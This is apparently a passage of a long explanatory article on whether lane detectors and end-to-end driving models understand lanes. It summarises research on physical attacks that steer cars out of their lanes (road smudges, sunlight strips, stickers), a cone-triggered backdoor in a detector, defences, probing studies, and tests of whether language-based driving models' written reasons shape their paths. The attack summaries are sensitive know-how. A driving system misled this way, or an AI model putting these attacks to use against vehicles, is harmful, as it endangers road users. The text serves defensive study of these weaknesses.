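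The last two columns count only cases in which the car moved 0.735 metres towards the side the attacker had chosen. LaneATT had the best accuracy both without an attack and with a false line, but false lines steered the car out of its lane more often with LaneATT than with any other detector. PolyLaneNet had the worst accuracy without an attack but was the hardest to mislead.

Sato and Chen conclude that standard scores give a false sense of robustness. The results support this, but the two halves of the comparison used different datasets, and TuSimple's images are brighter and have more contrast. They acknowledge that LaneATT may simply have been fitted too closely to those images. The simulation was also imperfect, since even without an attack the car strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path in 5% of cases with PolyLaneNet and 30% with SCNN.

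PolyLaneNet's resistance probably comes from its bias towards straight lines, which suits highways. Its resistance is therefore weak evidence that it has a concept of a lane, just as a program that always gives the same answer would pass the appearance test without having one. LaneATT starts from straight candidate lines, which may explain why a straight false line misled it so easily. But the test covered only one detector per family, so it can't show whether the whole family has this weakness.

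### Newer detectors and complete driving models

Detectors have improved since then, but attacks still work on some. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) describes a deliberate version of the sunlight illusions in LanEvil. Openings in a canopy beside the road let strips of sunlight fall on shaded asphalt. Three newer detectors, including CLRerNet, misidentified such strips as lane lines.

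In simulation, one added strip did not make openpilot leave its lane, even though the software detected it as a line. The car followed the real lines or the kerb instead. Two parallel strips did mislead it, because it then treated the space between them as the lane. Openpilot therefore seems to respond to a space with two sides, which is closer to a lane than a single line is. But the space between two bars of sunlight also has two sides, and it isn't a lane because it hasn't been assigned to anyone.

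The researchers then fitted a 2022 Honda Civic with a Comma 3X, an aftermarket device that runs openpilot. In a controlled area, the car left its marked lane, followed the strips and hit cardboard barriers. In a separate study with simulated drives, 83.6% of participants did not notice the strips, which suggests most people did not mistake them for lane lines.

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a shortcut instead of searching for an existing one. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes a LaneATT detector that learned from altered images to make an error when traffic cones appeared. With real cones on closed roads, the attack succeeded on 57 of 100 photographs. This shows how easily a detector can learn a false rule about cones, but not that detectors trained on unaltered data follow one.

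Other designs are vulnerable too. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used subtle roadside interference to attack networks that draw a lane map while driving. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patterns displayed on a vehicle ahead led end-to-end driving models along a route the attacker had chosen. A defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image made little difference. The attack was counted as a failure on four of 14 test routes, but even on those the car followed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route.

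*Off the Rails* (2026) describes attacks on four end-to-end models. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a random texture had no systematic effect. None of the planned paths on that drive left the road or went the wrong way. This is weak evidence that the models can stay in their lane under attack, because the attacker was trying to cause a collision, not a lane departure.

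It is harder to say how the cars now on sale would respond. The Tesla tests used software from 2018, and openpilot, not Honda's own system, steered the Civic. Research on traffic signs suggests that laboratory attacks may work less well on commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that published attacks worked every time on certain functions of commercial systems, but that overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign's location after detecting it, so hiding the sign for a moment has little effect. Such memory may help less with lanes, since openpilot combined information from successive images and the smudges still misled it.

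The rest of the driving system may also correct for a detector's mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but did not affect the car when tracking, planning and control were included.

### Drivers and other defences

Tesla responded to both studies of its cars by saying that the driver can take over. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, give some idea of how often that would work. They simulated openpilot 0.9.7 and added steering errors, based on those that earlier patches had caused, to the network's output. The study therefore measures the effects of errors, not whether the newer network is easy to fool.

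Without any intervention, every simulated car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. A simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48% of these accidents, and one who reacted after 1 second prevented 78%. Emergency braking with its own sensor wasn't designed for this purpose, but it prevented 41% because the car happened to be approaching another vehicle. Real drivers are less predictable than the simulated ones, which follow fixed rules, but the results don't support Tesla's claim that a driver can "easily" override the system in time.

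Simple image filters offer little protection. Sato and colleagues tried five, including blurring and compression, and the smudges still succeeded at least 99% of the time at settings that left normal driving unharmed. Filters also did little against strips of sunlight, although tracking lines over time blocked 58.5% to 68% of the false lines.

A more promising defence uses the confidence estimates that openpilot already produces for lane lines. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) found in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* that this confidence dropped sharply as the car approached the smudges, but stayed fairly stable on clean roads. The planner responded by relying less on the lines and more on a path predicted by the same network, but the attack had bent that path as well.

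Jiao and colleagues added a second network that estimated how uncertain each line was. When uncertainty rose, their planner kept to more cautious limits and used the most reliable of the last seven images. This reduced the car's sideways deviation by 55% to 90%. The method works without giving the network any information about lanes, because the car only needs to detect that its view has become unreliable.

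Jing and colleagues proposed checks that are closer to what a driver knows. A car could reject lines that are too small or turn too sharply, and use oncoming traffic or satellite positioning to detect that it is heading for the wrong side of the road. The last check might have stopped the crossroads attack even if the detector had accepted the stickers as a lane line. It would help less against smudges that push a car towards the verge. A high-definition map could show that the road had not bent, but Sato and colleagues note that ordinary errors in the car's estimated position would cause false alarms.

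### Does being fooled mean having no concept?

The main evidence that the detector lacks the concept of a lane is that the smudges change its output. Someone who knows what a lane is has no reason to change their answer because the road between two clear lines is dirty. The detector's output therefore seems to depend on something other than what makes that strip a lane. But a network could depend partly on irrelevant features and still have learned something about lanes.

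People can also misperceive something while understanding the concept involved. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. This doesn't mean the person lacks the concept of length. Similarly, the ghost markings described earlier can confuse drivers who know what a lane is. The smudges may disrupt a network's detection of the lines without affecting whatever it has learned about lanes. The drop in confidence that Jiao and colleagues found fits this explanation, since clear evidence of a bend would be unlikely to make a network less confident.

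The comparison with illusions is limited because a person who has measured the lines can act on the measurement and ignore how they look, but a simple lane-centring system has no similar way to override what its network detects. This is a weakness of the whole system, whether or not the network has the concept of a lane.

Another defence of the networks is that attacks often exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer, although people don't notice them. Ilyas and colleagues argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They trained networks on pictures whose labels matched only such patterns and looked wrong to people. The networks still did fairly well on ordinary pictures. If the same is true of roads, the smudges imitate a real pattern in road images.

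Sato and Chen's results are consistent with this. Smudges designed for one detector also pushed cars out of their lanes when another detector was steering, in 48% to 95% of scenarios depending on the pair, as we would expect if all four detectors had learned similar regularities from TuSimple. But this would show only that the networks are not malfunctioning, because relying on such a regularity is still pattern matching, however well it predicts.

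A third objection is that attackers look for the worst case, while ordinary tests measure the average. Let $e(I)$ be 1 if the detector misplaces the lane in image $I$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $P$ be the set of patterns $\delta$ that an attacker could put on the road. The two quantities are

$$\text{average error} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\,[e(I)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{\delta \in P}\, e(I + \delta)$$

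If only one dirt pattern in a billion misled the detector, the worst case would be 1, but a car would almost never meet that pattern by chance. The random texture in *Off the Rails* was harmless, which shows how much the worst case can differ from what happens by chance. LanEvil gives separate evidence that marks nobody designed can also mislead detectors, and this evidence is more relevant to ordinary roads than the smudges are.

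This objection is stronger as an argument about whether these networks are safe than about whether they have the concept of a lane. A network that followed only the lane rule would ignore even the one pattern in a billion, but we don't know whether people would meet that standard either. The most effective attacks use the network's internal values to search for a pattern, and nobody can do this with a driver's visual system. When Sato and Chen's attacker lacked this access, the smudges' success rate fell from 48–78% to 25–53%, depending on the detector. Perhaps a similar search on people would find dirt that made a straight lane seem to bend.

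These objections apply less to the Tesla crossroads result, because the problem there went beyond detection. Even if the stickers had been a real guide line, a driver would have had good reason not to follow them into oncoming traffic. The car did follow them, which suggests that nothing in that 2018 system checked whether traffic travelling in its direction was allowed there.

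## Can networks work out lanes that are not painted?

Lane lines usually stop at the edge of a large junction and start again on the far side. Drivers still know roughly where to go in between, and some networks can predict these unpainted lanes too. This is the best evidence that training can teach networks more than what paint looks like, because there is no paint inside the junction to match. There is weaker evidence that they have learned who may use a lane, or that a car's planned path depends on what they have learned.

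### From camera images to a matrix of lanes

Most networks that predict lane topology share one design. A recent example is TopoReach, which Kim, Lee and colleagues describe in *Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?* (2026). First, a standard image network takes images from cameras around the car and turns each small region into a list of numbers, called features, that describe what is there. A second network rearranges these features into a view from above. In TopoReach, this view is a grid of 200 by 100 cells, each about half a metre across, covering about 51 metres ahead of and behind the car and 26 metres to each side.

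The network then detects lanes using 300 "lane queries", each a list of numbers that serves as an empty slot for one lane. Over six rounds, the queries exchange information and collect features from the grid. Each query then outputs a confidence score and 11 points along a possible centreline, ordered in the direction of travel. A scene contains far fewer than 300 lanes, so training pairs each labelled lane with the query that fits it best and teaches the other queries to output "no lane".

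The last part of the network takes every ordered pair of lanes and scores whether the first feeds the second. Deaconu and Diosan (2026), in *TopoCurve*, write the correct answers as a matrix of zeros and ones. Suppose lanes 1, 2 and 3 approach a point where the road narrows, and lanes 4 and 5 continue beyond it. Lane 1 leads into lane 4, while lanes 2 and 3 merge into lane 5. The matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

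The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if traffic can pass from the end of lane $i$ directly into lane $j$. The two ones in column 5 show the merge, and two ones in a row would show a split. If traffic ran the other way, the rows and columns would swap. The matrix therefore records the direction of traffic, which the basic output of a lane detector leaves out.

### OpenLane-V2 and its scores

Most of this research uses OpenLane-V2, a benchmark released in 2023. According to *Unified Modeling of Lane and Lane Topology for Driving Scene Reasoning* (2026), it has two subsets of 1,000 scenes each, one based on Argoverse 2 and the other on nuScenes. Its labels cover centrelines, traffic lights and signs, the connections between lanes, and which light or sign controls which lane. More than half of the labelled centrelines run through junctions.

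The score for finding lanes is an average precision, as in online mapping, but a predicted centreline must stay within 1, 2 or 3 metres of the labelled one along its whole length. The score for connecting them is the average of the scores for each row and column of the matrix. If a network found all five lanes in the example but missed the connection from lane 3 to lane 5, row 3 would score 0, column 5 would score 0.5, and the other eight rows and columns would score 1. The total would be 8.5 out of 10, or 85%.

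If the network failed to find lane 3, the same formula would give only 35%, because the evaluation fills in false connections to and from a missing lane. A low connection score may therefore mean that the network missed lanes rather than misjudged where they lead.

| Network | Finding lanes | Connecting lanes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoNet (2023) | 28.6 | 10.9 | 39.8 |
| TopoMLP (2024) | 28.5 | 21.7 | 44.1 |
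| TopoLogic (2024) | 29.9 | 24.0 | 44.1 |
| TopoPoint (2025) | 30.3 | 27.6 | 48.0 |
| CoPo (2026) | 32.1 | 29.2 | 47.8 |
| TopoHR (2026) | 36.1 | 31.8 | 49.9 |
| TopoCurve (2026) | 33.9 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| TopoReach (2026) | 32.4 | 32.3 | 50.9 |

Kim and colleagues collected these results on the Argoverse 2 subset in November 2026. The overall score also includes finding lights and signs and linking them to lanes. It is an average that uses the square root of each link score, so TopoReach's 32.3 for connections counts as 56.8. *The 1st-place Solution for CVPR 2023 OpenLane Topology in Autonomous Driving Challenge* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the winner of the first OpenLane-V2 competition, which scored 55 overall. That score is from a separate set of test images, so we can't compare it directly with the table.

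Connection scores have roughly tripled since 2023, while scores for finding lanes have risen by about a quarter at most. These lane-finding scores are low partly because the task is poorly defined inside junctions. Drivers turning from the same lane into the same exit take slightly different paths, and the benchmark accepts only paths close to the one in its labels.

### A rule that needs no learning

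Much of the progress in connecting lanes needs no learned judgement about connections. In OpenLane-V2, one lane leads into another exactly when the end of the first touches the start of the second. Kim and colleagues replaced the last part of seven networks with a rule that connects two predicted lanes if the end of one is within 3 metres of the start of the other. For connections at junctions, the rule did better than the learned part in six of the seven networks. For the six older networks, it reached 93% to 97% of the best score possible with the lanes they had found.

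This does not show that the networks had failed to learn where lanes lead. To draw a centreline across bare asphalt from a left-turn lane to the correct exit, a network must already have identified that exit, and the rule only reads it from the drawn line. But the benchmark can't show how often networks identify the correct exit, because it counts a badly drawn path to the correct exit and a path to the wrong exit as the same error.

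Kim and colleagues therefore removed the centrelines inside junctions from the labels and connected each approaching lane directly to the exits it leads to. The typical gap between connected lanes was then about 20 metres, and the 3-metre rule found almost none of the connections. About half of the approaching lanes in the Argoverse 2 subset led to more than one exit, so a network could not simply assign one exit to each approaching lane.

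After retraining on these labels, the older networks achieved between 26% and 76% of the best score possible with the lanes they had found, and TopoReach achieved 88%. TopoLogic beat TopoMLP by 2.3 points on the original connection score but trailed it by 6.7 points on the new one. TopoLogic's designers had built in a shortcut, a bonus for lanes whose ends lie close together, which helps only when connected lanes touch.

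TopoReach instead compares the two lanes' positions and headings, which describe the turn between them, and uses information from all the other lanes to represent each one. This addition raised the connection score from 13.9 to 28.0 and left the score for finding lanes almost unchanged. So the gain came from better predictions of where lanes lead, helped by the designers' knowledge that turns matter.

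### Impossible connections

Even the best of these networks reports false connections between lanes. When Kim and colleagues gave the networks the correct lanes and had them predict only the connections across junctions, TopoReach could find 90% of the true connections, but about 22% of the connections it reported at that setting were wrong, compared with 33% for CoPo. In the paper's examples, older networks missed many connections and linked some lanes to exits that traffic in those lanes could not reach.

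Deaconu and Diosan note that a network can also return a path that is jagged or crosses itself if it predicts each point of a centreline separately. Their TopoCurve network instead returns the four control points of a smooth curve. It also compares the direction at the end of one lane with the direction at the start of the next, because two lanes can have ends close together but head opposite ways. These design choices rule out some absurd answers, so the absence of such errors is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

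The largest doubt is whether networks take traffic rules into account. A network could get most junctions right from layout alone, since right-hand lanes tend to turn right and opposite lanes tend to line up. A driver also knows that a no-left-turn sign removes a connection that the layout would allow. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a junction where a no-right-turn sign and a green light leave going straight on as the car's only legal option. If OpenLane-V2 has no path for a prohibited turn, the new labels have no connection for it, so training does reward a network for leaving it out. The scores don't separate these turns from ones that the layout rules out anyway, but a cue test could.

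Another possible explanation is that the networks memorized the roads, since the scenes come from the two datasets whose usual tests include many roads from the training data. Even so, paint matching does not easily explain how the networks predict directed paths across unmarked ground, or how the newer ones choose fairly well between several exits.

### Looking for lanes inside a driving model

An end-to-end driving model may never output a lane, so researchers who want to know whether it has learned about lanes have to examine its internal activity. In probing, they train a very simple reader on that activity. If $h$ is the list of internal values that an image produces at one layer, a linear probe computes

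$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat{y}$ matches some fact about the scene, such as whether the lane to the left is open. If the probe also predicts that fact correctly on new scenes, the model's activity contains it in an easily readable form.

A probe may find a fact that was already easy to read from the input, in which case its success does not show that the model worked the fact out. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by training a second probe on the raw input and counting only the first probe's improvement over it. The model may also carry information that it never uses. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that even a very accurate probe does not rule this out.

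To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene. They change the activity to

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

and let the model continue from there, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If raising the value for "left lane open" moves the planned path to the left, the model probably uses that information. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), changes of this kind altered how language-based models described a scene.

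Jeon and colleagues applied both methods to driving policies that receive a map and the positions of other vehicles instead of images. Probes recovered the policies' predictions of where a nearby vehicle would go. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, the policy's own plan, which they also read with a probe, often moved back towards a safe path. So these policies use some of what they represent about traffic, but the researchers did not look for lanes. The policies also drove worse when some of the surrounding vehicles were removed, even though this should have made driving easier, apparently because they had come to depend on vehicles that did not affect the right path.

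The study closest to the lane question is *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026). It examined a model that plans from a single front camera and never trained on maps or lane labels. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on it, which is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection, so that people can interpret the features one by one. Groups of features matched left turns, right turns and driving straight on in 98.3% of scenes. The model receives the instruction to turn or go straight as an input, which makes this result less impressive.

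Only a third of the variation in the features depended on the image, alone or in combination with other inputs. The rest came from the route instruction and the car's recent motion. But the image still affected the planned path. When the researchers edited a green light to red, the path changed from driving on to stopping, and adding a stop sign shortened the path.

The interventions gave weaker results. When Gagvani and colleagues manually raised the features that responded most to such edits, braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.17. The model evidently responds to red lights and stop signs, but the researchers have only partly found how.

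Models trained to draw a map as well as plan a path must contain some information about lanes, but the planner does not have to use it. *MAP* (2025) lists underuse of the predicted map among the neglected problems of end-to-end driving. Poh and colleagues found that a model can drive well with a poor map, which is consistent with planners underusing the map. None of these studies searched for an internal state that tracks which lane is open to the car, so the strongest test of whether a driving model has the concept of a lane has yet to be done.

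### Copying drivers without learning why they acted

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) also gives direct evidence that networks trained on recorded driving can base the right action on the wrong cue. In its example, a network learns to brake from images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off and it doesn't brake for pedestrians. If the dashboard were covered, the network would have to learn when to brake from the view of the road.

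With this kind of causal confusion, extra information makes driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, which compared a network that received only the current view with one that also received the car's recent positions. The network with the recent positions predicted recorded driving better. But when the two networks drove, it covered about half the distance of the other, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

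Codevilla, López and colleagues found a similar fault in simulated towns (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). In recordings, a stopped car nearly always remains stopped a moment later. Networks that received the car's speed learned this pattern and sometimes failed to move off again after stopping. More data did not reliably help, because most of the added driving repeated the same few simple behaviours. Beyond a certain amount, adding data could even worsen results in unfamiliar surroundings.

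Steering has the same weakness. On a motorway, the best guess at a driver's next steering angle is the last one, so a network can stay in its lane through most of a recording by copying that angle, without any information about lanes. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by first computing a rough answer from the latest image alone and giving it to the main network. The network can then easily reduce its errors by using that answer, which at least depends on the current road.

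These experiments are old, but the problem persists. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that a model can get competitive driving scores from the car's own motion and route instructions, with no view of the road. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that a planner depends less on the car's motion if designers process that motion separately from the scene. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites one group that instead blames a feedback effect, in which a network's own actions take it into situations the recordings don't cover. Under either explanation, a close match with recorded driving is poor evidence that a network follows lanes for the right reason.

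A test with roadworks shows how specific such a shortcut can be. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner in the CARLA simulator and gave it the exact road layout and the position of every object, so it could not fail by misreading an image. It scored 92.4 out of 100 on a standard driving test, compared with 97.0 for the rule-based driver it had learned from. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or beside the road, the planner still steered as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign, it planned a path straight into the obstacle.

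This is close to the invented cone rule discussed earlier. The planner reacted to cones rather than to whether its lane was open, although it had the information to tell the difference. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the training scenes, in which the simulator's roadworks hardly varied, so a planner trained on more varied roadworks might do better. The three cases are illustrations and don't give a failure rate.

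### A street map learned from taxi routes

A similar doubt arises when a network seems to have learned the layout of a whole city. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example was a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north, north-east, east". The networks learned only to predict the next direction. Some trained on the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and others on random walks.

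The networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and probes could read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activity in at least 91% of cases. But predicting a legal next turn is an easy test to pass. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

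Their stricter test compared two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal for both routes, so a network with a correct map should accept the same ones. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

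They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of routes that stayed valid to the end.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Later work suggests that the random-walk network had a largely correct street map and used it to choose turns, although Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had recovered the map. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas changed the network's internal record of the taxi's position to a different intersection one move from the destination, then checked whether the network chose the correct turn from there. At 94% of the intersections they could test, it did so in more than half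 of the trials.

The network made most of its illegal turns because it lost track of where it was. When it was still far from the destination on a long route, a situation that was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakened and the network confused that intersection with others. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The repair was incomplete, since success in a test with hostile detours rose only from 63% to 72%. A bad map drawn from a network's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its internal map is bad.

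In the network trained on shortest routes, the same change of position worked at only 15% of intersections, and the network failed every route in Beckmann and colleagues' detour test. The random-walk data contained far more routes than the shortest-route data, and the routes were far more varied.

These networks learned one fixed city and never saw an image, whereas a car has to work out an unfamiliar junction from its cameras. The comparison is still relevant to training on recorded driving, because competent drivers seldom drift out of their lane or take the wrong exit. Their recordings therefore resemble the shortest routes more than the random walks, and contain few examples of recovering from such mistakes.

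## Do driving models that use language reason about lanes?

Driving models that use language can often describe a road's lanes correctly and give reasons for a car to change lanes. But tests on several of them suggest that these reasons have only a limited effect on the paths the models plan, and sometimes almost none.

A good argument for adding language is that a language model's training text probably includes traffic codes, driving-test questions and descriptions of roadworks. A lane detector learns from images with lines drawn on them, without any stated rules. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which sets out driving rules by country, gives the British rule for shifted lanes as "Temporary rules override default markings". A model that had learned this rule could apply it to cones or barriers in arrangements that were not in its training data. By contrast, the planner described earlier that swerved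 for cones in the opposite lane had learned only how roadworks usually looked in its simulator.

NVIDIA, which develops the Alpamayo family of driving models, argues that reasoning about cause and effect matters most in situations outside a model's training experience. For such reasoning to help with lanes, the model has to recognise from its cameras which strip of road is open, and its planned path has to depend on that judgement.

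### From cameras to a sentence and a path

*EMMA* (2024), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes a simple way to make a language model output lanes. The model receives camera images and a request to estimate the road layout, then writes the layout as text, in lists of points.

NVIDIA's models can also write a reason for what the car should do. *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes one released in August 2026. The model takes four recent images from each of six cameras, the car's recent motion and some text. A language model with 32 billion parameters processes these and writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of its lane. A smaller network, called the action expert, then produces the path by refining random numbers over several steps into 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds.

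The path can depend on the images directly as well as on the sentence. If $x$ stands for everything the model receives, $c$ for the text it writes and $a$ for the path, the process is

$$c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means the model draws its output from a range of likely ones. Because $x$ appears in both steps, training could produce a model that writes an accurate sentence but plans almost entirely from the images.

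The reasons in the training data are also reconstructions. Alpamayo 2 Super learned from about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million explanations, which are synthetic rather than the drivers' own accounts. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an earlier NVIDIA model that used explanations in the same format.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces a later and much smaller version, Alpamayo 2 Edge. On a computer built for cars, it produces a path 0.16 to 0.19 seconds after receiving the images. It writes a reason only when needed, so there is often no text to inspect in routine driving. NVIDIA also built a model that grades the reasons and used it in developing Edge. A good grade is evidence that a reason is sound, but not that the path depends on that reason.

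### Would the answers be the same without the images?

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a test of whether models base their answers about driving on what the cameras show. DriveBench has 19,200 images and 20,498 questions, including how other road users are moving and what the car should do next. The researchers tested 12 commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, in 17 conditions. One used clean images, 15 used images degraded in different ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and one used no images.

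Without images, the models often gave plausible answers that scored about as well as their answers to clean images. They showed some ability to recognise spoiled images, but mentioned the problem only when asked about it directly.

A test can hide this weakness if most of its questions have the same answer. DriveBench draws on an older dataset, DriveLM, in which "going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of questions about the car's next movement. A model that scored 90% on such questions would be only about half of the way from the score for always answering "going straight" to a perfect score, since (0.90 − 0.786) / (1 − 0.786) is 0.53. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but found that common scoring methods, including grading by another language model, could still reward invented answers.

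The models in this study are now old, and most of its questions are not about lanes. But testing a model without images is still an easy way to find out how much of its score comes from general knowledge.

### Counting and connecting lanes

*RoadBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar check to lanes, testing 20 models on 3,040 cases from five Chinese cities. The models had to count the lanes in a photograph, identify which way traffic in each lane may go when given the correct number of lanes, and distinguish a main road from the service road beside it. The researchers compared the models with simple methods that don't use the image. These guess the number of lanes, look up the usual directions in a table, and choose the type of road at random.

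| Model, images from a car's camera | Counting lanes (F1) | Lane directions (accuracy) | Main or service road (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 28.4 | 60.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.6 | 44.1 | 53.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 32.2 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5 | 49.8 | 62.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after extra training | 43.3 | 70.8 | 83.0 |

GPT-5 beat the lookup table by only two points on lane directions, and Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse than the table. A correct answer about where a lane leads may therefore depend little on the image. After extra training on RoadBench's training images, the small Qwen model beat GPT-5 on directions, so a lack of relevant training explains part of the weakness. The gain might shrink on unfamiliar roads, however, because the training and test images came from the same benchmark.

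GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did substantially better on images where the markings were hidden but another cue, such as a sign, gave the answer. Lane detectors show the opposite pattern, since roads without visible lines are their worst category on CULane. The language-based models' main difficulty may be seeing thin lines of paint rather than working out what lanes are for. This evidence is limited to 46 images, all of which had another cue that settled the answer.

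RoadBench did not measure human performance. It kept only cases that a person could identify and assumed that someone with the relevant knowledge would get every one right. Real drivers would presumably make some mistakes, so the gap between models and people is uncertain.

Newer models are better but still make many errors when they have to read a whole junction at once. In November 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *PAVE*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 44 approaches to junctions in Tempe, Arizona, using satellite and street-level pictures rather than a driving camera. With one request per junction, the models counted the lanes correctly on 58% to 67% of approaches. Extra views did not help much. Adding street-level pictures to the satellite image reduced the share of lane layouts that GPT-6.1 Sol read exactly right from 63.6% to 49.2%, apparently because the model mixed up the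 lanes.

The researchers then had the models trace the edges of each lane, while ordinary code measured the widths and compared the trace with a separate reading of the same approach. If the two disagreed in certain ways, the model had to look again. The instructions also included general traffic knowledge, for example that a parking strip often becomes a turning lane near a junction. The share of correct lane counts rose to about 90% for both models, and the share of exactly correct layouts rose to 90.9% for Claude and 85.6% for GPT. So the models could interpret most of the lanes when code kept track of the geometry. The method takes 18 or 19 requests per junction, so it suits map-making better than driving. It is also designed to record the permanent layout, even where roadworks have changed it.

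Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Lane Topology Awareness in Autonomous Driving?*, tested models more directly on how lanes connect. They showed the models the lanes already drawn from above, along with a view from the car, so mistakes could not come from failing to detect the lane markings. They asked whether two pieces of lane joined end to end, whether a piece lay inside a junction, which of two pieces was further left, and whether two arrows pointed the same way.

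GPT-4o averaged 73.5% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 70.2%, compared with 46.0% for random answers. GPT-4o correctly answered 81.5% of the questions about connections but only 67.8% of those about arrows, a serious weakness in a model that must tell its own lane from an oncoming one. Two models built for driving, RoboTron-Drive and Dolphins, scored 50.3% and 47.1%. Training on driving data may not be the cause of their low scores, because InternVL3-8B, a general model of similar size, scored 49.9%. Chen and colleagues did not test people on the same questions. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

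### Does the stated reason produce the path?

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the reasons that four models wrote, left the images alone, and measured how far each model's path moved. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or rewrote it to recommend a different action, such as moving left instead of right.

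Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path the model plans from its own text, $a_T$ the path after the edit, $a_{\text{para}}$ the path after the paraphrase, and $D$ the average distance between matching points on two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows the results in metres for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events.

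| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Different action | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo-1.5's path responded to the meaning of the text, but the largest effect was only about a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras. Removing the text changed AutoVLA's path more than changing the text's recommendation did. The researchers tested ORION, the fourth model, on other scenes, where changing the recommendation had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

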